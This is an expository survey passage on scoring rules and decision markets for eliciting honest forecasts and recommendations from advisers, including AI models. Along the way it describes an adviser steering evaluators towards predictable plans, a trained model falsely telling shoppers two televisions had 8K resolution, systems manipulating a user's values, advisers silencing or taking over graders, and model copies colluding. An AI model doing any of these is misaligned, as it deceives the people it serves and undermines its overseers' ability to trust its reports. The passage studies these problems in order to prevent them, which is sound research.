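Othman and Sandholm (2010), in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, proved that no symmetric score can solve this problem when there is one adviser and the evaluator always takes the action with the best forecast. No such score can guarantee that the adviser does best by leading the evaluator to the best action and reporting that action's true probabilities. A symmetric score, such as the log or Brier score, treats success and failure alike, so it stays the same if the outcomes swap names.

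For two outcomes, the convex function G(p) from the section on scoring rules shows why. It gives an honest adviser's expected score when success has probability p. With a symmetric scoring rule, G(p) = G(1 − p), so a strictly convex G is lowest at p = 0.5. The adviser therefore prefers the evaluator to choose whichever plan has a chance of success furthest from 0.5. If one plan has a 60 per cent chance and another has a 10 per cent chance, the adviser expects a log score of −0.673 from the first and −0.325 from the second, so it has an incentive to steer the evaluator towards the second plan, which will probably fail.

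A score that also used the forecasts for rejected plans would not help. Boeken and colleagues show that if the evaluator always takes the action that looks best, a score that rewards honesty can depend on those forecasts only through their effect on the choice. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) studies an evaluator who designs both the score and the rule for approving proposals, and finds that the evaluator's best approval rule removes the incentive for honesty.

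An evaluator could give up symmetry and reward success more than failure, but this would put the evaluator's preferences into the score. The alternatives are to stop always taking the best-looking action, to score something other than the chosen action's result, or to use more than one adviser. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats such remedies as interchangeable parts of a scoring system, which may be right mathematically, but they require very different things of the evaluator.

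### Leaving the choice partly to chance

An evaluator could usually take the best-looking plan but sometimes take another, so that every forecast has some chance of being tested. This alone is not enough. If the evaluator takes the best-looking plan 99 per cent of the time, the adviser in the first example still expects a higher score from reporting 0.2 for A (−0.566) than from honesty (−0.692).

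Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe the missing step, which is to divide each score by the chance that the evaluator had of taking that action. Let d(A) and d(B) be those chances, and let s(A) and s(B) be the expected scores of the two forecasts. The adviser then expects

d(A) × s(A)/d(A) + d(B) × s(B)/d(B) = s(A) + s(B).

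The chances cancel, so the adviser gains nothing by changing them. It does best by making each forecast as accurate as possible, as if the evaluator were going to test both plans. Honest forecasts earn −0.693 − 0.562 = −1.255, and reporting 0.2 for A earns −0.916 − 0.562 = −1.479, whichever plan the lie makes more likely.

Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question from each exam. If students know that some questions are more likely to be marked, they will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and giving more weight to the questions that are less likely to be marked.

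Every action needs a nonzero chance of being chosen. If an action has no chance, two advisers who disagree only about that action would expect the same score from any given report. The same report is then best for both, although their beliefs differ, so at least one of them has no incentive to be honest. With a single adviser, some scores let the evaluator rule out an action after certain reports, but Chen and colleagues show that such reports are too rare to be useful.

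The evaluator can still keep their preferences private. After reading the forecasts, they can set the probability of choosing each action however they like, as long as every action has some chance and the adviser believes in advance that it will. Their preferences affect which action gets the highest probability, but not how they score the forecasts.

The harm from the random draw depends on how bad the worst plan on the list is. Taking plan B once in a hundred decisions lowers the overall chance of success by only 0.25 percentage points. But the method also requires the evaluator to give some chance to any plan that the forecasts show to be disastrous. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* admits that it is "simply not credible" for a manager to hire the slower developer in order to keep forecasters honest. If advisers suspect that the manager will ignore the draw whenever it selects the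 slower developer, they lose the incentive to forecast honestly.

Making bad choices rarer makes the scores more extreme. If plan B has a 1 per cent chance of being chosen, the evaluator multiplies the score for its forecast by 100. An honest adviser gets about −0.70 when the evaluator takes A. When the evaluator takes B, the adviser gets −28.8 if the plan fails and −138.6 if it succeeds. The adviser's score therefore has a standard deviation of about 7.3, while lying about A lowers it by only 0.22 on average. A person might refuse such a gamble, and training a model would take a great many decisions to distinguish the benefit of honesty from noise. Hudson notes that the amount of training data required grows without limit as the chances approach zero.

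Evaluators who pay in money also need a budget. In Chen and colleagues' method, an action's minimum chance is the most that the evaluator could owe for its forecasts before any multiplication, divided by the budget. The preferred action gets the remaining probability. If the evaluator could owe up to 50 pounds on each action and has 1,000 pounds, each action needs at least a 5 per cent chance. The evaluator can then take the preferred action 95 per cent of the time if there are two actions, but only 55 per cent of the time if there are ten. With twenty, every action must have the same chance. *Securities Based Decision Markets* shows how traders could buy and sell securities in such a market with the same expected payoffs, but the evaluator must still choose partly at random.

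### Scoring a proxy

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* keeps the deterministic choice but has the adviser forecast noisy evidence the evaluator holds about the actions, such as a private test result, instead of the chosen action's outcome. The evaluator can score this forecast whichever action they choose, so the adviser gains nothing by steering them.

In the paper's simulations, a signal is positive two thirds of the time for a plan that would succeed and one third of the time for a plan that would fail. An adviser who gives a plan probability p of success should therefore forecast a positive signal with probability

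s = (2/3)p + (1/3)(1 − p) = (1 + p)/3.

For plan B this is about 0.417, and the evaluator can recover the adviser's belief by calculating 3s − 1 = 0.25. Because the signal is weak, any error in the forecast of the signal triples when the evaluator converts it, and the adviser's penalty for misreporting p is only a ninth of what it would be under a Brier score on the real outcome.

The evaluator also has to know how reliable the signal is, or learn this from experience, and the adviser must not see the signal in advance. If the evaluator has no private evidence, it can offer one adviser a share of the profits for revealing what it knows, and ask the others to forecast what that adviser will reveal. This works only if the advisers do not collude. The simulations tested only the version in which the evaluator has private evidence. With two actions to choose from, learning agents in that version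 did about as well as a calculation that used all of their information.

Boeken and colleagues subtract the unpredictable part of the score, a method that requires repeated outcomes. This also removes the reward for choosing the more predictable plan. But the adviser in the example then scores zero on average whether it tells the truth about A or makes it look worse than it is, as long as its forecast for the chosen plan is accurate. It therefore has no reason either to lie or to help the evaluator find the better plan.

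### Two advisers in competition

Hudson's remedy is to ask at least two advisers and pay each one only for being more accurate than the others. If the evaluator takes action a and the outcome is x, adviser i receives

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ,ₐ, x) − the average of s(pⱼ,ₐ, x) over the other advisers j,

where pᵢ,ₐ is adviser i's forecast for that action and s is an ordinary strictly proper score. The payments always add up to zero. Choosing a more predictable plan raises everyone's ordinary score by the same amount, so nobody gains from it.

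The evaluator also needs a way to handle disagreement between advisers. In Hudson's main version, the evaluator judges each plan by the most favourable forecast any adviser gives it, then chooses the plan that rates best. The table shows this for plans A and B, with two advisers who both know the true probabilities.

| First adviser's forecasts (A, B) | Second adviser's forecasts (A, B) | Plan taken | First adviser's expected score |
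|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25 | A | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25 | A | −0.223 |
| 0.2, 0.25 | 0.2, 0.25 | B | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.25 | 0.2, 0.25 | A | 0.223 |
| 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.6 | B | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.6 | B | 0.253 |

If both advisers understate plan A's prospects, either can gain 0.223 by telling the truth, because one favourable forecast is enough to make the evaluator choose A. If both overstate plan B's prospects, either can gain 0.253 by telling the truth, because the other's exaggeration still leads the evaluator to choose B. Hudson's proof generalises these two cases. An equilibrium is a set of reports in which no adviser can gain by changing its own. Both kinds of lie give some adviser a way to gain, so in every equilibrium all the advisers report the best plan's true probabilities, and the evaluator takes that plan without having to gamble on any of the others.

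The forecasts for rejected plans are less reliable. In the example, the advisers could report anything from about 8 to 50 per cent for plan B without giving each other a reason to change. Above 50 per cent, the evaluator would take B and expose the exaggeration. Below about 8 per cent, a rival could gain by claiming slightly more than 50 per cent, because the evaluator would then take B and reveal that the low forecast was further off. An evaluator who finds that A has become impossible should therefore ask again before choosing B.

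Hudson offers two ways to get honest forecasts for more plans. The first is for the evaluator to always take a plan on which the advisers disagree, which makes honesty strictly best for every plan. However, a little noise in the forecasts could then lead the evaluator to choose a terrible plan. A safer way is to randomise only among plans the evaluator finds acceptable, which gives advisers a reason to be accurate about all of those plans.

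Using several advisers and rewarding each by its own score alone would not work. Hudson proves that, apart from rules that behave oddly outside equilibrium, a symmetric score for several advisers creates the right incentive only if it is zero-sum. Developers are therefore unlikely to create that incentive by accident.

The plans on the list also need to be specific. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant but does not say what they would order. A forecast that the professor will not enjoy the meal may lead them to order something cheap, so the adviser can still influence the result. Listing every dish at every restaurant prevents this but makes the list much longer. The evaluator can search a long list by repeatedly splitting it in half and asking which half would lead to the better choice. For 1,024 options, this takes only ten comparisons.

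Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately let the models improve their scores by influencing a simulated evaluator's choice. Models trained with an ordinary score became very accurate about the actions the evaluator took, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell, and the evaluator's results stopped improving. With the zero-sum score, both accuracy and results kept improving. In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to influence the evaluator's choice. Scoring two slightly different forecasts from the same model against each other removed this behavior faster than training in which influencing the choice brought no reward.

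In the main experiments, the simulated evaluator had some chance of choosing any action, so the experiments did not directly test the claim that zero-sum scoring works when the evaluator always takes the best plan. The results changed little when the evaluator chose only from the better half of the actions. The experiments support the basic mechanism, but do not show how a language model advising a real person would behave.

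### What the competition takes for granted

The proof assumes that the advisers know the same things. Suppose instead that the second adviser is ignorant and reports 0.5 for both plans. The evaluator averages the two advisers' forecasts, a rule that Hudson shows also works for two equally informed advisers. If the first adviser is honest, the averages are 0.5 for A and 0.375 for B, so the evaluator takes A and the first adviser scores zero. If it reports 0.2 for A, that plan's average falls to 0.35, the evaluator takes B, and the first adviser gains 0.131. The ignorant adviser's score is the same for both plans, so subtracting it does not reduce the first adviser's incentive to steer the choice.

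The problem is harder when advisers have private information. The evaluator's choice of a plan reveals something about the other advisers' reports, so each adviser does best by forecasting what would happen given that choice, which may differ from what it originally believed. *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, a longer account of the same work, suggests that no combination of score and decision rule is likely to make advisers honest from the start in such cases. Letting advisers revise their forecasts in public might bring them to agree, but an adviser could also bluff early on to mislead its rivals.

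Two copies of one AI model would share the same knowledge, but their incentive to be honest would depend on how each reasons about the other. A copy has a reason to be honest if it treats the other's answer as fixed. If it instead reasons that the other will answer exactly as it does, it expects to score zero whatever it says, and the incentive disappears. Developers would need to know which way the model reasons, and how to ensure it reasons the first way is still an open problem, according to the longer account.

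Collusion cannot raise the advisers' combined score, which is always zero, but it can serve other aims. Two advisers who both want the evaluator to choose plan B can agree to understate how well plan A would turn out, without lowering either's score. The boss of two rival forecasters might want them to do this, and two copies of a model might do it if training has made them favour the same plans.

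*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* offers a different remedy for an adviser with a stake in the decision. The evaluator compensates the adviser for what it loses when its forecast leads to an action it dislikes, which requires knowing the adviser's stake. As Chen and colleagues point out, that work also assumes that the action does not affect the forecast event, so it does not solve the problem of plans A and B.

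### Where the evaluator's preferences enter

The zero-sum score does not include a preference for success over failure, so an evaluator who wanted failure could use the same formula. The evaluator applies their preference when comparing the forecasts and choosing an action. With two outcomes and equal costs, they only need to know which outcome is better, but more outcomes require finer judgments.

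*Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of a company deciding whether to replace its software. The table shows the probabilities and how much the company values each outcome.

| Outcome | Value to the company | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
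| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

The old software has an expected value of 7.6 and the new software 7.45, so the company should keep the old one. If the forecasts mention only "success" and "failure", and the company values each at the midpoint of the outcomes it covers, the expected values become 7.4 for the old software and 7.75 for the new. Every probability in these shorter forecasts is accurate, but they omit the fact that most failures of the new software would be major, so the company replaces its software.

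Someone has to choose the list of outcomes, but the evaluator may not know which distinctions matter. Hudson and colleagues prove that no score can reliably lead a single adviser to supply the shortest adequate list. Sometimes a list with no distinctions is adequate, so the score would have to rank that list highest, and the adviser could then offer it every time.

Two advisers can do better. The first proposes a list of outcomes and earns more if the list is shorter. The second may split the outcomes further, and if this changes the evaluator's choice, the second adviser wins a large reward taken from the first. In the software example, the first adviser can safely merge "exceeds target" with "meets target", but merging the two kinds of failure would let the second adviser win by splitting them again. This method uses the evaluator's preferences without writing them down, because the evaluator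 has to say what they would choose under each list.

Hudson and colleagues tried the idea on software tests, where a weaker model had to judge which of two programs was better without seeing the code. When they asked Claude Opus 5 for useful tests, it supplied nearly 14 on average. Insisting on brevity cut this to just under 2 but made the judge less accurate. When prompts described the two-adviser game and told the model to maximise its score, it supplied fewer tests and the judge was more accurate than with the ordinary prompts. The researchers ran only the first move of the game, so this result shows that the instructions were useful but does not show that competition kept the model honest. They also trained eight other models using rewards from a version of the game. Six came to use fewer tests, and only one of the eight became significantly less accurate.

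Even with honest forecasts and a well-chosen list, the company has to decide whether a 45 per cent chance of exceeding its target is worth a 20 per cent chance of major failure. It must be able to say which set of forecasts it prefers, but it need not explain its answer to the advisers or assign a number to each outcome.

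## Scoring recommendations by their results

The company choosing between old and new software could ask its adviser which to use rather than compare forecasts. It would follow the recommendation and then pay the adviser according to the results. Such a payment scheme is called a decision scoring rule. It drops the symmetry between success and failure that Othman and Sandholm's theorem assumed, which lets the evaluator always take the recommended action, without random choices or competing advisers. Hudson and colleagues call this a partial workaround because the evaluator learns less about the action than it would from a full forecast.

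*Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) considers a firm that hires a consultant. The consultant recommends one action and gives probabilities for its outcomes. The firm takes the action, observes the outcome and pays an amount that can depend on the forecast and the outcome, but not on what another action would have led to. The payment rule is proper if the consultant maximizes its expected payment by recommending the action with the highest expected utility for the firm and forecasting its outcome honestly. A fixed fee meets this definition without rewarding honesty, so the harder question is which kinds of honesty a proper rule can strictly reward.

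Scoring the forecast alone does not work because it can reward a consultant for recommending a bad action. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, the best action leads to any of m outcomes with equal probability, and another action always leads to a bad outcome. Under a quadratic score, an honest forecast earns 1/m on average for the best action and 1 for the bad one. If m is ten, the consultant earns ten times as much on average by recommending the bad action.

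### Why the adviser has to hold shares

Suppose two plans have the same expected utility, but a rule gives a higher average score for an honest forecast of the first. If the second plan then became very slightly better, the adviser would still score higher on average by recommending the first. A proper rule must therefore give the same average score for honest forecasts of all plans with the same expected utility.

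This also removes the penalty for some false forecasts. Let G be the expected payment for an honest forecast, as in the earlier account of proper scoring rules. G is now constant along any line of forecasts that share an expected utility. A tangent to G at one point on such a line touches G along the whole line, so an adviser can report a different forecast from the same line without lowering their expected payment.

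In the software example, the old software had an expected value of 7.6. Probabilities of 40, 35, 9 and 16 per cent, from the best outcome to the worst, also give 7.6. The adviser could report these instead, raising the stated chance of a major failure from 5 to 16 per cent, without lowering its expected payment. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from degenerate cases, a proper rule can strictly reward honesty about which action is best and what its expected utility is, but not about anything else in the forecast of its outcome. With only two outcomes, the expected utility determines the probabilities, so the rule can strictly reward honesty about those too.

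They also show that the payment must be a fixed amount plus a multiple of the result's utility. Both can depend on the adviser's report, but the multiple can never be negative. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, Oesterheld and Conitzer use an adviser whose pay rises exponentially with utility to illustrate what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose a safe plan is always worth 1, and a risky plan is worth 2 with probability 0.45 and otherwise 0. The safe plan is better on average, at 1 compared with 0.9. But an adviser paid e raised to the power of the utility expects more from the risky plan, about 3.9 compared with 2.7.

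A payment of the permitted form amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the evaluator's project, with each share paying, for example, one pound per unit of utility. An adviser with some free shares wants the project to go well, so it recommends the best plan, but it has no reason to say how well it expects the plan to go. The evaluator can find this out by selling shares at a rising price. The adviser will buy until the next share costs as much as it expects a share to pay, so the number it buys reveals its estimate.

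For plans with positive expected utility, the simplest such rule pays

m × y − m²/2,

where m is the expected utility that the adviser reports and y is the utility of the result. The adviser in effect buys m shares at a price that climbs steadily from 0 to m, for a total of m²/2. If the plan's true expected utility is μ, the adviser expects

μ²/2 − (m − μ)²/2.

The first term is larger for better plans, and the second penalises a false report. The example below applies the rule to plans A and B, which succeed with probabilities 0.5 and 0.25, when success is worth 1 and failure 0.

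| Plan recommended | Expected utility reported | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| A | 0.7 | 0.105 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.031 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 |

The adviser does best by recommending A and reporting 0.5, whereas the log score gave it a reason to steer the evaluator to B.

The evaluator should set the worst possible outcome at 0. If success instead counted as 0 and failure as −1, the expected utilities would be −0.5 for A and −0.75 for B, and the same formula would pay more for B (0.281) than for A (0.125), even though B is worse. This happens because a negative m gives the adviser a negative number of shares, which is a bet against the project.

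### Other preferences and fuller forecasts

Some evaluators do not maximise expected utility. Chen and colleagues found that, apart from a technical condition, a score can draw the best recommendation from a single adviser exactly when a convex function of the outcome probabilities can represent the evaluator's preferences. The preferences of an evaluator who maximises expected utility can be represented this way. Those of a parent with one ticket and two children may not be, because the parent might prefer tossing a coin to giving the ticket to either child outright. An adviser's expected score for a coin toss between two actions can never exceed its expected score for the higher-scoring action, so no score can make the coin toss the adviser's best recommendation.

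If the convex function is strictly convex, a score built from it rewards both the best recommendation and an honest forecast of every outcome's probability. This could suit an evaluator who values predictability for its own sake. It does not help one who only maximises expected utility over three or more outcomes, because the function is then constant along some stretches and so is not strictly convex.

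Such an evaluator can get a full forecast by using two advisers. The first recommends an action and receives shares, while the second forecasts the result of that action and receives an ordinary proper score. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a case where this works because the evaluator always follows the first adviser's recommendation. If the company would drop the plan after hearing the second adviser forecast a major failure, that adviser could again steer the company towards whichever plan is easiest to predict.

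When several advisers can all affect the decision, and none can rule out in advance what another might know, each must face a proper decision scoring rule. So no adviser may sell shares short, because short selling would let it profit if the project failed. The evaluator also cannot pay advisers according to how much they change its mind. In a prediction market, a trader who agrees with the current price expects to earn nothing, but a strict decision scoring rule pays an adviser even if its information turns out to be useless. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest basing each adviser's number of shares on how much the evaluator would have paid in advance for that adviser's information.

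A human adviser may also need a large share of the profit before doing any research. Suppose research would raise the project's expected profit by v, at a cost that only the adviser knows. An adviser who gets a fraction α of the gain will skip research that costs slightly more than αv, and the company could lose nearly (1 − α)v. If the research costs almost nothing, the company overpays by nearly αv. Setting α to one half minimizes the worst-case loss. In their work on contracts, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no other payment scheme gives a better guarantee, and that with n advisers each should receive 1/(n + 1) of the profit, so a company with ten advisers would keep only one eleventh.

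When an AI model's reward is a number used in training, the evaluator gives up no profit to reward it. The model also cannot refuse to cover a loss if the project turns out badly, as a human adviser might.

### When the evaluator has to know its utilities

The formula uses the utility of only the outcome that happened, and the evaluator needs that number only at the end. For example, someone who could never assign a value to every holiday they might take can usually say how much they enjoyed the one they took.

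The evaluator can also decide which plan to use. It asks the adviser for full conditional forecasts, picks the plan whose forecast it likes best, and calculates m from that forecast using its own utilities. Suppose the outcome the evaluator wants is worth 1, but the adviser does not know whether the evaluator wants plans A and B to succeed or to fail.

| Adviser's forecasts (A, B) | Expected payment if the evaluator wants success | Expected payment if the evaluator wants failure |
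|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25 (honest) | 0.125 | 0.281 |
| 0.2, 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.080 |

The adviser loses money either way if it understates A's chance of success, so it doesn't need to know what the evaluator wants. Being uncertain about this can even help, because it gives the adviser a reason to be accurate about every plan that some plausible evaluator would choose.

In this version, the evaluator has to compare whole forecasts as well as rate a result, and must apply the same values both times. If a company chooses software for its reliability but rates the result by its cost, the adviser will gain by shaping its forecasts so that the company picks the cheap option.

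### When the advice affects the grade

An adviser scored on results does best by recommending whatever it expects the evaluator to grade highly. The recommended plan is the best one only if the grade reflects how good the result was. Advice can keep the grade from reflecting this by changing what the evaluator knows, what they value, or whether they can report at all.

A rating given before the result is known depends on what the adviser has led the evaluator to expect. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to advise shoppers, with another model playing the shopper and rating the advice. The simulated shopper rated the conversation either as soon as it ended or after seeing a simulated result, such as whether the television they bought had the resolution they needed. During training with immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the real value of the purchases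 fell. One model trained this way told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

The researchers then had 200 people use the two kinds of model in ten shopping scenarios. A purchase scored −1 if it failed the buyer's requirement, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

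| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so nobody could have used them to tell which model gave better advice. This is good evidence for waiting for results before rating advice, at least when the results are as easy to check as a television's resolution. It is weaker evidence for doing so with advice on careers or public policy, where effects take years to appear and have many causes. Even in the shop, people who didn't buy anything learned nothing further, so their later ratings would not reveal that an adviser had talked them out of a good purchase.

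Simulating the results avoids the wait. Liang and colleagues point out that if the simulation ignores what the adviser said, the adviser cannot improve its grade by raising the shopper's hopes. This holds even if the simulation is inaccurate, although the adviser could then learn to recommend the wrong things.

Waiting does not help if the advice changes the evaluator's values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob would initially value seeing them at −100, but seeing them would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who values it at +100. If Bob grades the system at the end, it scores highest by converting him, even if it acts only once. The researchers warn that grading by a person's final values gives the system "carte blanche" to influence them.

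The evaluator could instead judge the advice by Bob's original values, but would then have to record them before the advice was given, and would lose much of the convenience of grading afterwards. Original values can also be a poor guide. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging a client's unhealthy habits of thought because the client approved of them at the start. In another example, a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet would hate the life once he had it, and an assistant that followed his original wishes would keep him in it. They compared eight ways of deciding which values should count, and each either rewarded some undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many cases the system could do nothing.

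An evaluator can reduce the danger by having someone who never heard the advice grade the result. The advice has not changed that person's values, but those values may differ from the evaluator's, and the grader still needs accurate information about what happened. An investment adviser who recommends a fund that hides its losses could get a good grade from any grader who relies on the fund's accounts.

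In an extreme case, the recommended plan leaves nobody able to grade it. The evaluator could decide in advance to treat a missing grade as the worst possible result. This would deter an adviser from silencing the grader, but not from taking over the grading and reporting a success.

### Advisers with a stake of their own

So far, the adviser has cared only about its payment. Suppose it also gains s if the evaluator chooses plan B, and holds c shares that each pay 1 if the chosen plan succeeds. Recommending A is worth 0.5c to the adviser and recommending B is worth 0.25c + s, so it will recommend A only if c is at least four times s. With other plans, the adviser may recommend one whose expected utility for the evaluator is up to s/c below that of the best plan. The evaluator can make this loss small by giving the adviser more shares, but cannot guarantee that the adviser will name the best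 plan, because two plans may be almost equally good.

An evaluator that knows how much an adviser stands to gain from a decision can cancel that stake. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* gives the example of a division head who forecasts demand for a product and wants the company to develop it. The company promises her an ordinary proper score, minus whatever she personally gains from its decision. Her gain and the deduction cancel out, leaving only the score. The company does not have to reveal in advance how high the forecast must be for development to go ahead. But she may refuse to take part unless the company also compensates her for what she could have gained from the decision she prefers. Advice is therefore cheapest from people whose interests are close to the company's or whose stakes are small.

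A rough estimate of the stake is often enough. Suppose the company knows the division head's gain to within £1,000, always deducts the low end of its estimate, and charges her £100,000 times her Brier score. Misreporting her forecast by d costs her £100,000 × d² on average and earns her at most £1,000, so she will never misreport by more than 10 percentage points. Such a small misreport changes the decision only if her true forecast is close to the company's threshold, where developing the product and dropping it are almost equally good.

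Wüthrich, York and Parkes study a harder problem in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, where the evaluator does not know the stakes and the size of its response depends on the forecast. In their example, a city decides how much to spend on flood barriers. Suppose it will spend £10 million times the reported probability of a severe storm, and that the adviser, who has ties to a builder, gains 1p for every pound spent. The city charges the adviser £1 million times its Brier score. Exaggerating the probability by d then gains the adviser £100,000 × d but raises its expected charge by £1 million × d². The adviser does best by exaggerating by 5 percentage points, which makes the city overspend by £500,000.

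Increasing the charge tenfold would reduce the exaggeration to half a percentage point, but no finite charge removes it, because a very small lie always gains the adviser more than it costs. Wüthrich and colleagues prove that every payment scheme has this limitation if the decision depends on the forecasts at all. The distortion grows at least in proportion to the advisers' total stakes divided by the evaluator's budget. Spreading the same stakes and budget over more advisers can reduce it, but each adviser then has less reason to work hard on the forecast.

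Bribes are easier to deal with because somebody has to pay for them. Suppose the adviser has no ties to the builder, but the builder earns 10p on every pound the city spends and offers the adviser 1p of it. The bribe increases spending by £500,000 and earns the builder an extra £50,000. But if the city would have spent £6 million anyway, the builder has to pay the adviser 1p on each of £6.5 million, or £65,000, and ends up £15,000 worse off. Wüthrich and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, a large enough budget makes every bribe unprofitable. A preference that an AI model has picked up in training is more like a personal stake than a bribe, since no third party has to keep paying for it.

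### Forecasts that reward harmful acts

Some forecasters can affect the event directly rather than through the evaluator's decision. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) point out that a prediction market on whether a terrorist attack will happen may reward terrorism, and that a company's internal market on a product launch may reward sabotage. An employee who thinks a launch has a 50 per cent chance of being on time expects a Brier score of 0.25 from an honest forecast. By sabotaging the launch and forecasting a probability of 0, the employee makes the forecast accurate and gets a perfect score of 0.

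Shi and colleagues call a scoring method principal-aligned if it gives forecasters no incentive to take actions that harm the evaluator. The share-based rule above meets this condition when there is a single forecaster. If an on-time launch is worth 1, an honest forecast of 0.5 earns 0.125 on average, while sabotage followed by a forecast of 0 earns nothing. The evaluator has to specify only that it wants an on-time launch and how much that is worth. It can't skip this step, because a score that treated both outcomes alike could not protect against sabotage.

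Preventing harmful acts becomes more expensive with more forecasters. Markets normally save money by paying each forecaster only for improving on the previous forecast. Suppose the previous forecaster said 0.8 and the employee believes 0.5. Under the share-based rule, an honest correction earns the employee 0.045 on average. Sabotaging the launch and reporting 0 earns 0.32, because subtracting the previous forecaster's score gives the employee a bet against the launch. The evaluator can avoid this by paying every forecaster for their full score, with nothing subtracted. Wüthrich and colleagues report that Shi and colleagues showed that, with n forecasters, preventing harmful acts may cost up to n times as much as paying forecasters who have no influence on the event.

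## How much of the evaluator's preferences has to be stated

An evaluator can give an adviser shares in a project only if it can put a number on the project's result. Many evaluators can't do this. They may know what matters to them but not how much, or know only what they want to avoid. A partial preference specification, which states some preferences but not a full utility function, can still rule out many bad plans.

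### A list of what matters

At a minimum, an evaluator has to state which features of the result matter and that more of each is better. If an evaluator comparing a few plans forgets a feature, the only consequence is that they get no forecast about it. Forgetting one is more dangerous if the adviser searches thousands of plans for the one that does best on the listed features, because that plan will tend to sacrifice whatever the list leaves out.

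*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a website that recommends content. Its owner cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, and the owner's utility is the sum of all four. Attention and page space are scarce, so the squares of the four quantities cannot add up to more than 100. Because well-being is very hard to measure, the owner tells the system to maximise only revenue and engagement. The table shows what could happen if no quantity can fall below 0.

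| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Variety | Well-being | Listed total | Owner's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The owner's utility rises at first and then falls below its starting point, even though the listed total improves throughout. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a system settles into a stable state, every unlisted quantity ends at its lowest possible value. If variety is unlisted, for example, the system can keep trading a little of it for more revenue as long as any remains. They also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if an unlisted quantity can fall far enough, provided that pushing the world far in any direction eventually becomes impossible or undesirable.

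Neth objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this second result doesn't show that things will get worse when the lowest possible values are not very low. The result also doesn't apply to anyone who thinks there is a limit to how bad things can get. In Neth's example, an evaluator values happiness and beauty equally but asks only for happiness. If the search starts from 3 units of each, it ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, which is worse than the original total of 6. If it starts from 2 units of each, it ends in the same place, which is slightly better than the original total of 4.

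Neth proposes a simpler warning sign. An incomplete list will eventually make things worse than they are now if some unlisted feature is above its minimum today and every achievable state with that feature at its minimum would be worse than today's. The evaluator can check this just by ranking states of the world. The website's owner might be sure that a site with no variety at all would be worse than the present one, however much it earned. That is enough to show the list is dangerous, even if the owner cannot measure variety well enough to add it.

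The owner could tell the system to leave everything unlisted as it is, but the system would have to be able to identify those things. The owner could also keep revising the list to cover whatever currently matters most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this works in small steps if the system never wastes anything. A wasteful system might destroy much variety for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe policy would be to switch it off immediately. Neth also considers letting the system run and stopping it once things get worse. The owner then needs only to tell better from worse, but may notice too late if the damage is delayed, or blame the system for damage that has another cause.

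### An ordering of outcomes

An evaluator who can rank the possible results from worst to best can reject some plans without giving any numbers. For example, suppose there are three plans, and each can have a bad, middling or good result.

| Plan | Bad | Middling | Good | At least middling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Q | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| R | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

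Let a bad result be worth 0, a good one 1 and a middling one m, which lies somewhere between them. A plan's expected utility is then

m × (chance of at least a middling result) + (1 − m) × (chance of a good result).

Both chances are higher for P than for Q, so P is better for everyone who shares the ordering. Decision theorists say that P stochastically dominates Q, meaning that P is at least as likely as Q to produce any given outcome or a better one, and more likely for at least one outcome. R also dominates Q, so the evaluator can rule out Q.

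Neither P nor R dominates the other. R is better when 0.05m + 0.8 exceeds 0.3m + 0.6, that is, when m is less than 0.8. The evaluator does not need to know m exactly, only whether it prefers an 80 per cent chance of a good result and a 20 per cent chance of a bad one to a middling result for certain. If it does, it should choose R.

Like Blackwell's ordering of information sources, stochastic dominance leaves many pairs unranked. If we draw the outcome probabilities for two plans at random, with every combination equally likely, an ordering of n outcomes is enough to compare them in 2/n of cases, which is all cases with two outcomes, two thirds with three, and a fifth with ten. Real plans are not random draws, but the calculation suggests that an ordering is most useful when the evaluator can describe the results in a few broad grades.

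### A range of values

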